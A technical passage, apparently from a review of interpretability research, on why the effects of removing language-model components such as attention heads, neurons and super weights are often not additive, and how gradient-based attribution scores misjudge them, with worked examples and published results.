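Giving each pair of components its own score can improve on an additive model, but GPT-2's 64,512 vectors form about 2.1 billion pairs, too many to fit in practice. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It masks words or sentences in the input instead of parts of the model. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", additive scores treat "never" and "fails" as separately positive, although the positive meaning comes from their combination.

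SPEX uses a Fourier transform to write the model's output as a sum with one term for every subset of the input's features. The sign of each term depends on whether an odd or even number of its features is masked. An additive model keeps only the constant and the terms for single features. SPEX also looks for the few large terms among the rest:

1. It chooses masks that combine the terms into groups, so that each measurement gives the total of one group.
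2. It changes the masks in a planned way, which flips the signs of some terms.
3. If a group contains only one large term, the pattern of flips identifies its features, much as an error-correcting code identifies damaged bits in a message.

Kang and colleagues found that, on inputs with up to about 1,000 features, SPEX reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than additive scores did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as highly transferable because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but notes that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

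SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. It uses the fact that a large interaction among several features usually comes with large terms for smaller groups of the same features. Decision trees build up combinations one feature at a time, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the model and then computes the interactions from the trees. In tests on inputs, additive regression stopped improving with more runs, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. This suggests that the additive model's remaining error came from missing interactions rather than too little data.

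### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups of 96 heads. For each group, they ran 5,000 random ablations, which removed about half the heads on average, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used ProxySPEX and an additive regression to choose which heads to keep.

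On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy in every group of layers and at every number of heads kept. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones. An additive ranking of heads therefore loses useful information, and the loss may be greater near the output.

Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the interactions. First, accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Removing either of two heads alone might lower the margin without changing the answer, while removing both makes the answer wrong. Accuracy then shows an interaction even if the effects on the margin add up exactly. Second, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate for the missing ones. The scaling factor depends on how many heads remain,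 so the effect of one head depends on the others in its layer. But they used the same rule in all layers, so it does not by itself explain why the interactions grew.

### Changing several components together

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured joint effects more directly. They used activation patching on prompts about people in stereotypically male or female occupations. They replaced attention patterns and neuron activations with their values from the same prompt with "she" changed to "he", then measured how much this changed the model's preference between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation.

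In GPT-2 small, they patched pairs of attention heads from layers 6, 8 and 9 and subtracted the sum of the two separate effects from the joint effect. For some pairs, the joint effect was clearly larger or smaller than the sum. They did the same for pairs of feed-forward layers and concluded that the additivity reported by Shah and colleagues and by Syed and colleagues does not hold in general.

Part of this departure from additivity may come from the way they measured the effect. Let r be the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. Then

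effect = (r after patching ÷ r before patching) − 1

If each of two components doubles r, each has an effect of 1. If both together multiply r by four, their joint effect is 3, while the sum of their separate effects is 2. The effects would be additive on a log scale, because each component would add log 2 to the logarithm of r. The distortion is small when the effects are small, as they were for most attention heads, but it can be very large for neurons.

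A practical test of additivity is whether ranking components by their separate effects finds a good set, because if effects add, the components with the largest effects form the best set of any given size. Yan and colleagues compared this ranking with the best of 1,000 random sets, a greedy search that adds one component at a time, and their own joint search, which trains a graded switch for every component. They left out the greedy search where it would have taken more than two days. The table gives the effect of patching 20% of the attention heads on the WinoBias prompts.

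| Model | Best random set | Ranked by separate effects | Greedy search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.096 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.247 | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.394 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.393 | 0.531 | – | 0.563 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.073 | 0.090 | – | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.326 | 0.358 | – | 1.007 |

In four of the five models, the simple ranking achieved at least 93% of the effect of the best method. Interactions exist in these models, but ignoring them when choosing heads reduces the effect only slightly. In the fifth, Llama-3.2-1B, the simple ranking barely beat random selection, and the joint search found a set with almost three times the effect. Additivity in one transformer is therefore weak evidence for additivity in another, even one of similar size.

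The gap was much larger for neurons. When Yan and colleagues allowed up to 15% of GPT-2 small's neurons to be selected, the simple ranking produced an effect of 141 and the joint search one of 8,655. On a logarithmic scale, where independent effects would add, the corresponding ratios are about 5.0 and 9.1, so the joint search's advantage is less than a factor of two. In GPT-2 medium, the joint search reached an effect of 68 million with only 5% of the neurons. An effect that large means that the probability of one continuation is almost zero, and it is weak evidence of how well the selected neurons represent gender.

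Yan and colleagues also patched activations, whereas Shah and colleagues zeroed weights. Both sets of results can be right, since the two studies also used different models, objectives and ways of choosing components.

### Predicting removals in larger models

Most of these experiments used small models or a few layers of a larger one. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tested removing one component at a time throughout models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Its method treats a transformer as a graph of linear connections by fixing the attention proportions and neuron activations at their values from one forward pass. It needs no gradients or trial ablations.

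The method scores a component by how strongly its output affects the inputs to later layers. For a later feed-forward layer, the strength of this effect is the size of the component's output after multiplication by the layer's first weight matrix. For a later attention head, it is how much the component's output makes the head's matching scores vary between positions, because adding the same amount to every score would not change the attention pattern. The component's total score is the sum of these strengths over all later heads or feed-forward layers.

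To check the scores, Chen and colleagues subtracted a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later feed-forward layers, and measured the rise in perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. They made 156 removals in Pythia-6.9B and ranked them by score and by rise in perplexity. The average correlation between the two rankings within a layer was 0.86 for attention layers and 0.90 for feed-forward layers. Across five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, this average ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

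These correlations are easier to achieve than those for COAR. Chen and colleagues tested about five components per layer and chose ones with widely different scores. With five components, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking still gives a correlation of 0.9. The damage also varied by four to five orders of magnitude, so even a rough score could separate the most important components from the least important. The scores have no sign, so they cannot identify components whose removal would improve the output.

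The results show that a calculation without trial ablations can rank the effects of single removals in a fairly large language model, but they do not test whether those effects are additive. A direct test would remove several components from Pythia-6.9B together and compare the rise in log perplexity with the sum of the rises from removing each component alone. Log perplexity is the better scale because perplexity is an exponential function of the average loss, so effects that add in the loss multiply in perplexity.

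## Why can a gradient misjudge a removal in a transformer?

First-order scores assume that J is nearly linear in each weight and that the effects of separate removals add up. Several ordinary parts of a transformer break these assumptions, and the resulting errors can exceed a factor of a hundred. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, therefore calls gradients a local proxy and notes that researchers usually check gradient rankings with real interventions.

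### Products

Let J = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, so J = 6. The gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives both a score of 6. Each score equals the drop in J when that factor alone is removed (set to zero). Removing both also lowers J by 6, but the two scores add up to 12.

The second-order term of the Taylor expansion supplies the missing +6, which is the product of the two displacements, −2 and −3, and the mixed second derivative of J, which is 1. The estimate becomes 6 − 12 + 6 = 0, the correct final value.

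Attention contains such a product. A head multiplies a query vector from one position by a key vector from another to get a match score. The softmax function then turns the match scores into attention proportions. One matrix produces the queries and another produces the keys. Without biases or extra normalisation, the weights of the two matrices have the same total score, because doubling either matrix doubles every match score. Adding the two totals therefore counts the effect of the match scores twice.

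In the gated feed-forward layers common in recent language models, each neuron computes a gate and a second value from the same input, multiplies them, and passes the product through its output weights. Where the gate's function is nearly linear, J behaves like the product of these three factors. If the factors are 2, 3 and 1, J is 6 and each factor scores 6, so the predicted fall for removing all three is 18, but J actually falls by only 6.

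Double counting distorts a ranking less than it distorts a predicted total, since the factors of an important product should all score high. But an editing method that removes a fixed number of top-scoring weights may use many of those removals on effects it has already removed.

### Saturation

A head that attends almost entirely to one position has a nearly flat softmax. With only two positions, the proportion of attention on the first is

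p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

where g is the gap between their match scores. If g = 10, p is 0.99995. The slope is p(1 − p), or about 0.000045, so the first-order estimate for removing the gap is 10 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005. In fact p falls to 0.5. The real change is about 1,100 times the estimate.

The gradient can also overestimate the effect of a removal. If one weight contributes +10 to the gap and another −10, the gap is zero and the slope is at its maximum of 0.25. The estimated change from removing either weight is then 2.5, even though a proportion can't change by more than 1 and the real change is 0.5.

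In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights. They compared attribution patching with activation patching and looked for components that the gradient wrongly ranked as unimportant. Many were queries and keys that substantially changed the attention proportions when replaced. The weights that produce queries and keys affect J only through those proportions, so a saturated softmax lowers the scores of these weights too.

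The flat or curved step can also be many layers away from the removed component. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's output as that neuron changed. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). So inspecting the nearest nonlinear function is a poor way to decide whether to trust a score. Their experiments changed activations, but the total score of a row of weights equals the attribution patching estimate for zeroing that row's output, so weight scores have the same errors.

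### Why normalisation makes scores cancel

Suppose that multiplying a set of weights by any positive number c leaves J unchanged:

J(cw₁, cw₂, …, cwₙ) = J(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

The right-hand side does not depend on c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. The chain rule gives the derivative of the left-hand side. At c = 1, the two together give

w₁·∂J/∂w₁ + w₂·∂J/∂w₂ + … + wₙ·∂J/∂wₙ = 0

The terms are the first-order scores, so the scores of these weights sum to zero, whatever J measures.

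The simplest case is a matrix followed directly by normalisation. Doubling the matrix doubles its output, and normalisation cancels the doubling. If the layer has a bias, the set must include the bias too, or only part of the output doubles. Some language models normalise each head's queries and keys this way, so the balance holds separately for each head's query weights and key weights.

The same argument covers a much larger set of weights in a pre-norm transformer, which normalises the input to each attention and feed-forward block but not the residual stream itself. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, write each update as

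h_new = h + Block(Norm(h))

Suppose we multiply every weight that writes to the residual stream by c. These weights are the token embeddings, any learned position embeddings, and the output matrices and output biases of all the blocks.

1. The embeddings start the residual stream, so its initial value becomes ch.
2. The first block normalises ch and gets the same input as before. Its internal activations do not change.
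3. The block's output matrix and bias are c times as large, so its output is too. The sum of the old stream and the new output is therefore c times its former value.
4. The same happens at every later block, and the final normalisation removes c before the unembedding matrix computes the logits.

The logits do not change, so neither does J, and the scores of all these weights sum to zero. This requires untied embeddings, meaning that the model does not reuse its embedding matrix as its unembedding matrix. With tied embeddings, step 1 would also multiply the logits by c. We also ignore the tiny constant that normalisation layers add to avoid dividing by zero.

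A single layer's scores need not sum to zero, but if their total is positive, the remaining scores must have a negative total. If J is a logit difference of 5 and every writing weight is set to zero, the scores predict no change in J. But in a model without biases in its normalisation or unembedding, all the logits would become zero and J would fall by 5.

### What a negative score means

Some scores may be negative only because they must balance positive ones. Removing a weight with a negative score might not raise J.

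Consider two outputs, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The network divides both by their joint length, √(w₁² + w₂²), and a later layer multiplies the results:

J = w₁w₂/(w₁² + w₂²) = 2/5 = 0.4

The scores are 0.24 for w₁ and −0.24 for w₂. Shrinking w₂ slightly does raise J, as the negative score predicts, because it brings the two outputs closer to equal. But removing w₂ altogether reduces J to zero, because the later layer needs both outputs, whereas the score predicts a rise to 0.64.

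Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found a similar contradiction in real language models. Their measure, weight-adjusted gradients, is the first-order score with J equal to the negative of the loss, so removing the lowest-scoring weights should improve the model. But when they set those weights to zero, three models with 3 to 12 billion weights quickly lost the ability to write code and solve arithmetic problems, much as when they zeroed the highest-scoring weights. In the smallest model, LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights was enough to bring accuracy close to zero on most of the tests.

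Datta and colleagues measured the accuracy of generated answers, not the loss that the scores predict, and they did not trace the damage to normalisation. Removing many weights together could also have caused interactions between them. Still, the result shows how misleading a score's sign can be without an ablation to check it.

### Large activations behind a normalisation layer

Normalisation can also hide the importance of a single very large activation. Suppose one component of a vector is 100 and another is 1, and J is the second component after dividing by the vector's length:

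J = 1/√(100² + 1²) ≈ 0.01

The large component has a score of about −0.01, so the predicted rise in J from removing it is 0.01. The actual rise is 0.99, because only the small component is left and J becomes 1. As the large component shrinks, J barely changes until the two components are similar in size, then rises steeply.

Transformers contain such activations, called massive activations, usually at the first token and in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), clipping them severely damages the model, because they work with normalisation to rescale all the other components.

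Chen, Lin and Yao proved that normalisation limits the gradient passing back through it, and that this limit is inversely proportional to the size of the input. Many heads attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to attend to, a pattern called an attention sink. In a language model, every later token can attend to the first, so the gradients from all those tokens accumulate there. The researchers argue that massive activations develop because they shrink this accumulated gradient before it reaches earlier layers. When they reduced these gradients in another way during training, the sinks remained but the massive activations became much weaker.

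This mechanism may help training, but it makes first-order scores less informative. A first-order score is a component's size multiplied by its gradient. When a component dominates a normalised vector, its large size makes its gradient small.

### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, removing the component lowers J by 0.1. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the total score is 0.01, a tenth of the correct value.

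Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation between paths as a second reason why attribution patching misses components. They examined three feed-forward neurons that a change to the method had raised from very low rankings. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled most of it. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation could explain its low ranking only if its indirect paths cancelled each other.

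If two paths really do cancel, removing the component has little effect and a low score is right. But when they nearly cancel, a small relative error in one path becomes a large relative error in the remainder.

### Backup components

Another part of the network sometimes compensates for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another, which partly made up for the disabled layer. Earlier work had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small that behaved similarly.

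A gradient accounts for a backup that responds in proportion to small changes, but not for one that starts only after a large change. Let a main head contribute m = 1 to J, and compare two possible backups:

| Backup's contribution | Main head's score | Actual fall without the main head | Actual fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × (1 − m) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| max(0, 0.8 − m) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

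Both backups contribute nothing while the main head works normally, and both contribute 0.8 when it is missing. The first backup responds to even a small weakening of the main head, so the gradient includes its compensation. The second doesn't respond until m falls below 0.8, so the main head's score is five times the effect of removing that head alone.

Each backup has a score of zero because it currently contributes nothing. The summed scores therefore predict that removing both heads will cause a fall of 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Only the scores that were wrong for the single removal are right for the joint one.

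*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text. It replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output on other text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing them still caused a small but noticeable change in the logit.

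Massive activations can also compensate for each other's removal. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) removed the largest channels at the sink token of a partly trained Pythia-410M. Removing any one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

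### Expert routing

In mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b, the alternative sub-networks in each feed-forward layer are called experts. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give the output of such a layer as

y = sum of gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x) over the k experts with the largest gᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output and gᵢ(x) is its share according to a small router, which applies a softmax to its own scores. The gradient covers changes in the shares of the chosen experts but not changes in which experts the router chooses. Weights in experts that a token does not use have a gradient of zero for that token.

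For example, imagine a layer that uses one of two experts. At full strength, the first would contribute +5 to J and the second −5. The router's scores are 2.0 and 1.9, which give shares of 0.525 and 0.475, so the layer uses the first expert and J is 2.62. One router weight supplies 0.2 of the first expert's score. The first-order estimate for removing it is

0.2 × 5 × 0.525 × 0.475 ≈ 0.25

In fact, the first expert's score falls to 1.8, the layer switches to the second expert, and J drops to −2.62. This drop of 5.25 is 21 times the estimate. Removing a weight in an earlier layer can cause the same switch by changing the router's input.

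The effects of a switch vary widely. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) altered the routing of a model that uses eight experts at a time. Keeping the chosen experts but discarding the shares the router gave them raised perplexity on WikiText by 49.7%. Sampling experts from the router's probabilities instead of taking the top eight raised it by 310%, and choosing them at random by 1,667%. The choice of experts matters more than their exact shares.

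Engmann and colleagues found that changing a single layer did much less damage. OLMoE, another model of this type, uses eight of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. In the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431. An isolated switch in an early layer may therefore do little damage, even though switches throughout the network can ruin the output. Neither experiment counted how often zeroing other weights causes a switch, and that count is needed to estimate how much routing adds to the error of first-order scores.

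### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found single weights whose removal wrecks a language model. They compared removing one of these super weights from Llama-7B with removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of which were larger.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
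| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Each model examined had between one and six super weights, all in the matrices that write feed-forward results back to the residual stream, and mostly in early layers. The super weight in Llama-7B multiplies an already large activation to produce a massive one, which the residual stream carries through the rest of the network. Removing the weight shrinks that massive activation by 75% and makes common words and punctuation much more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the unedited model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the massive activation recovers only about two fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect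 accuracy in other ways.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the damage in five models by removing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights of the same type of matrix, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, but picking the largest weights does not find them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* also describes super weights inside a few critical experts.

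### Do gradient scores detect super weights?

Yu and colleagues found super weights without using gradients. They ran one prompt and looked for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward output matrices. There seems to be no published test of where the known super weights fall in a first-order ranking, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The score of a super weight is its value times its input activation times the gradient at its output. The first two multiply to roughly the massive activation itself. In the earlier example with components of 100 and 1, normalisation made the score of such an activation about a hundred times too small. But removing a super weight has an enormous effect, so the weight could still rank near the top even if its score is a severe underestimate.

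McClendon and colleagues measured something close to this score. They multiplied each weight that writes to a massive activation's channel by its gradient of the training loss, added up the products, and divided by the squared length of those weights. The result was only about 0.0001 in the Pythia model they studied. Normalisation may not be the only cause, because training also tends to make the gradient of this loss small. Larger scores of opposite sign could also have cancelled in the sum.

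Subramanian and colleagues changed candidate super weights and random weights by 0.0001 and compared the effects on the loss. The candidates' effect was 3.39 times as large on average and 72 times at most, but the median ratio was only 1.09, so the loss was hardly more sensitive to a typical candidate than to a random weight. However, they had not confirmed by removal that these candidates were super weights. A first-order score would also multiply the sensitivity by the size of the weight, which favours large weights.

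Datta and colleagues showed that first-order scores can find some critical weights that other rankings miss. In LLaMA3.2-3B, removing weights chosen by the product of size and gradient did much more damage than removing a similar number chosen by size or gradient alone. But most of the weights chosen by the product were in the last layers, whereas known super weights are mostly in early ones, and they did not check whether the two groups overlap. A simple, direct test would be to compute the scores for Llama-7B and look up the rank of its one known super weight.

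### Are these problems specific to language models?

Most of these causes also apply to diffusion models. The UNet in Stable Diffusion has query-key attention, gated feed-forward layers, softmax functions and normalisation, so the calculations for products, saturation and cancelling scores apply there too. The balance also holds for all the weights that write to the residual stream of a pre-norm diffusion transformer, as long as the model has a final normalisation and everything it adds to the stream comes from those weights. Fixed position vectors would break the exact balance.

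Saturated attention may partly explain why CAD edited feed-forward layers much better than attention layers, but it cannot explain why CAD did worst on the residual connections, which contain no softmax.

Several of these causes are probably stronger in language models than in image models. A language model's first token is visible to all later tokens, which encourages attention sinks and the massive activations that accompany them. Attention between parts of an image usually has no such ordering. Massive activations also occur in vision transformers, but the evidence that removing one weight can ruin a model comes from language models. Expert routing is common in large language models and absent from Stable Diffusion's UNet, although a diffusion model with experts would have the same abrupt switches.

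Cancellation and backup can occur in any network with several paths to the output. The direct measurements come from language models, so they do not show which kind of network has more of either. In diffusion models, a later denoising step can also compensate for damage from an earlier one, or make it worse. CAD's scores omit this effect because J compares predictions at one step at a time.

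## How large are first-order errors in language models, and can they be corrected?

In most tests on language models, the median error of first-order estimates for attention heads was between 4% and 19%, depending on the model and on what replaced the head's output. The estimates are often much less accurate for the few heads with the largest effects, especially when a model recalls a fact. Several corrections work well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The best measurements come from changing activations, and nobody seems to have made comparable ones for single weights.

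### What errors in activations show about weights

Zeroing a row of weights has the same effect as zeroing its output at every position, and the first-order estimates of the two effects are equal, so their errors are too. Similarly, zeroing an attention head's output has the same effect as zeroing the weights that write it to the residual stream. Tests that replace activations with zero at every position therefore apply directly to these groups of weights. Most tests instead replace activations with those from another prompt, which changes the network in a different way.

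Errors for single weights should usually be smaller. Suppose a weight supplies a hundredth of a unit's output, and the error comes mainly from the second-order term. Zeroing the weight moves the output a hundredth as far as zeroing the whole row, so the predicted effect is a hundredth as large. The second-order error grows with the square of how far the output moves, so it is a ten-thousandth as large. A 30% relative error for the row therefore becomes 0.3% for the weight. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradients to work better for smaller components.

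An edit that removes thousands of weights loses this advantage. Removing the whole row brings back the 30% error. Weights in different layers also interact, and testing one component at a time cannot detect these interactions.

### Early measurements

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The two sets of scores agreed weakly, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, and they concluded from this that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

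The slope does not establish this, because in an ordinary least-squares fit it equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so a slope of about a half means that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread. The weak correlation alone would produce that slope. Attribution patching did overestimate some edges, however. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the worst outlier towards its replacement value, its effect levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the full effect.

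The scores were still useful for finding circuits. On a task where GPT-2 small has to name the right person, only six edges with scores beyond ±0.25 were outside the circuit researchers had already identified. A circuit search can still work when the scores are the wrong size, as long as the important edges score higher than the others. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues got better results by discarding low-scoring edges before testing the rest with activation patching.

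Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, which adds two repairs to attribution patching. The first deals with saturated attention. When a query or key changes, AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second repair, GradDrop, addresses effects that cancel each other. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes a score each time, and averages the absolute values. Suppose a component in a 36-layer model has a direct effect of 1 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.99 through one later layer. Its ordinary score is 0.01. Blocking that later layer gives a score of 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the total by 35 and gets about 0.04. If the true effect is 0.1, the new score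 is still too low, but the component ranks higher.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results can halve the computation. It also discards the sign, so it cannot identify negative components. Its benefit shrinks when scores cover many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

Kramár and colleagues also devised a statistical test that gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect AtP* missed. They set aside the top-scoring components, patched random subsets of the rest, and compared the average effect of subsets that contained a given component with that of subsets that did not. The test assumes that effects are roughly additive.

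The AtP* experiments measured how well the method ranks components but did not check the size of its estimates. Users were expected to verify the top components by activation patching, which would expose any overestimates, but CAD has no such step.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors and corrected them with the next term of the Taylor expansion. If a is an activation and δ is the change that patching makes to it, then

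J(a + δ) − J(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to a. Attribution patching keeps only g·δ. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how quickly the second derivatives change along the way.

H can be very large, but the correction requires only the product Hδ. The first backward pass gives g, and a second backward pass differentiates the single number g·δ to give Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ. On three small models, the whole calculation took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

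A single correction can fail when the change is large. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each step, which reduces the error bound by a factor of K². The table shows the results of both versions on the saturated softmax from the previous section, where the gap between two match scores falls from 10 to 0.

| Method | Estimated fall |
|---|---|
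| Gradient only | 0.0005 |
| One second-order correction | 0.0027 |
| Five steps | 0.45 |
| Actual fall | 0.50 |

To find estimates that need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. They call this ratio the reliability score, although a higher value means a less reliable estimate. It is 5 in the softmax example. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

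Correcting only the flagged components saves time. For GPT-2 on the name task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. A threshold of 0.3 can flag too few components. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it flagged 15% of components and reduced the median error by 24%, whereas correcting every attention head reduced the typical error by about 90%.

A correction that uses only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function takes less compute, but that curvature is almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network, and the correction left errors above 750%. On Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0%.

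For neurons, the errors depended on whether Zhang and Wang changed the neuron's value before or after the activation function. Before it, median errors were 33% to 35% in three models, and the correction reduced them to between 12% and 16%. After it, median errors were only 4% to 6% in the two Pythia models tested, so there was little to correct. Changing the value before the function corresponds to scoring the neuron's incoming weights, and changing it after corresponds to scoring its outgoing weights. This suggests that the total score of the outgoing weights better estimates the effect of removing the neuron, although these tests did not use zero as the replacement value.

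### Names, years and facts

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads on three tasks:

- **Names:** the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The replacement activations come from a prompt with a name swapped.
- **Years:** the model completes "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year. The replacement prompt has a random token in the third position.
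- **Facts:** the model completes a factual statement, again with a random third token in the replacement prompt.

J was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
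| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Years | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Years | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
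| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error for names but only 8% for facts. Facts had large errors in every model tested, so model size does not explain the difference.

Factual recall is the closest of these tasks to a concept someone might want to erase. But a random token can turn the prompt into nonsense, and the third token may not identify the subject. The resulting change in activations may therefore be unusually large and have little to do with the fact.

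Large changes alone may not explain why the corrections failed. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients on one head at a time, which must give the exact effect with enough points along the path. With ten points, the error for facts was 63.9% in Pythia-410M and 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as with the five-step correction. The two methods therefore agreed with each other but not with the measured effect. J may change abruptly in a part of the path that both methods miss, or the estimates and measurements may differ for a reason other than curvature. With many more points, the error should approach zero in the first case and level off above zero in the second.

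The typical head was much easier to correct. On factual prompts, the median error across all heads fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The metrics differ, but the heads with the largest effects, which matter most for editing, clearly benefited least.

Better estimates barely changed the overall ranking. On the name and year tasks, one correction changed the rank correlation with measured effects by less than 0.005. The gains were mostly near the top of the ranking. For example, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 and ranked it 27th, while the corrected estimate of 0.40 ranked it 12th.

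### Replacing activations with zero

Zhang and Wang also tested replacing activations with zero, which is the closest of their experiments to ablation. The table compares the median errors for zero with those for activations taken from other prompts.

| Model and task | Zero | Zero, after one correction | Other prompts | Other prompts, after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
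| Pythia-410M, names | 9.4% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 19.2% | 4.1% | 17.0% | 3.5% |

First-order estimates of the effect of zeroing a typical component were therefore reasonably accurate, and one correction removed half to five sixths of the error. Errors for the most important components can be much larger than these medians, as they were in the results for facts.

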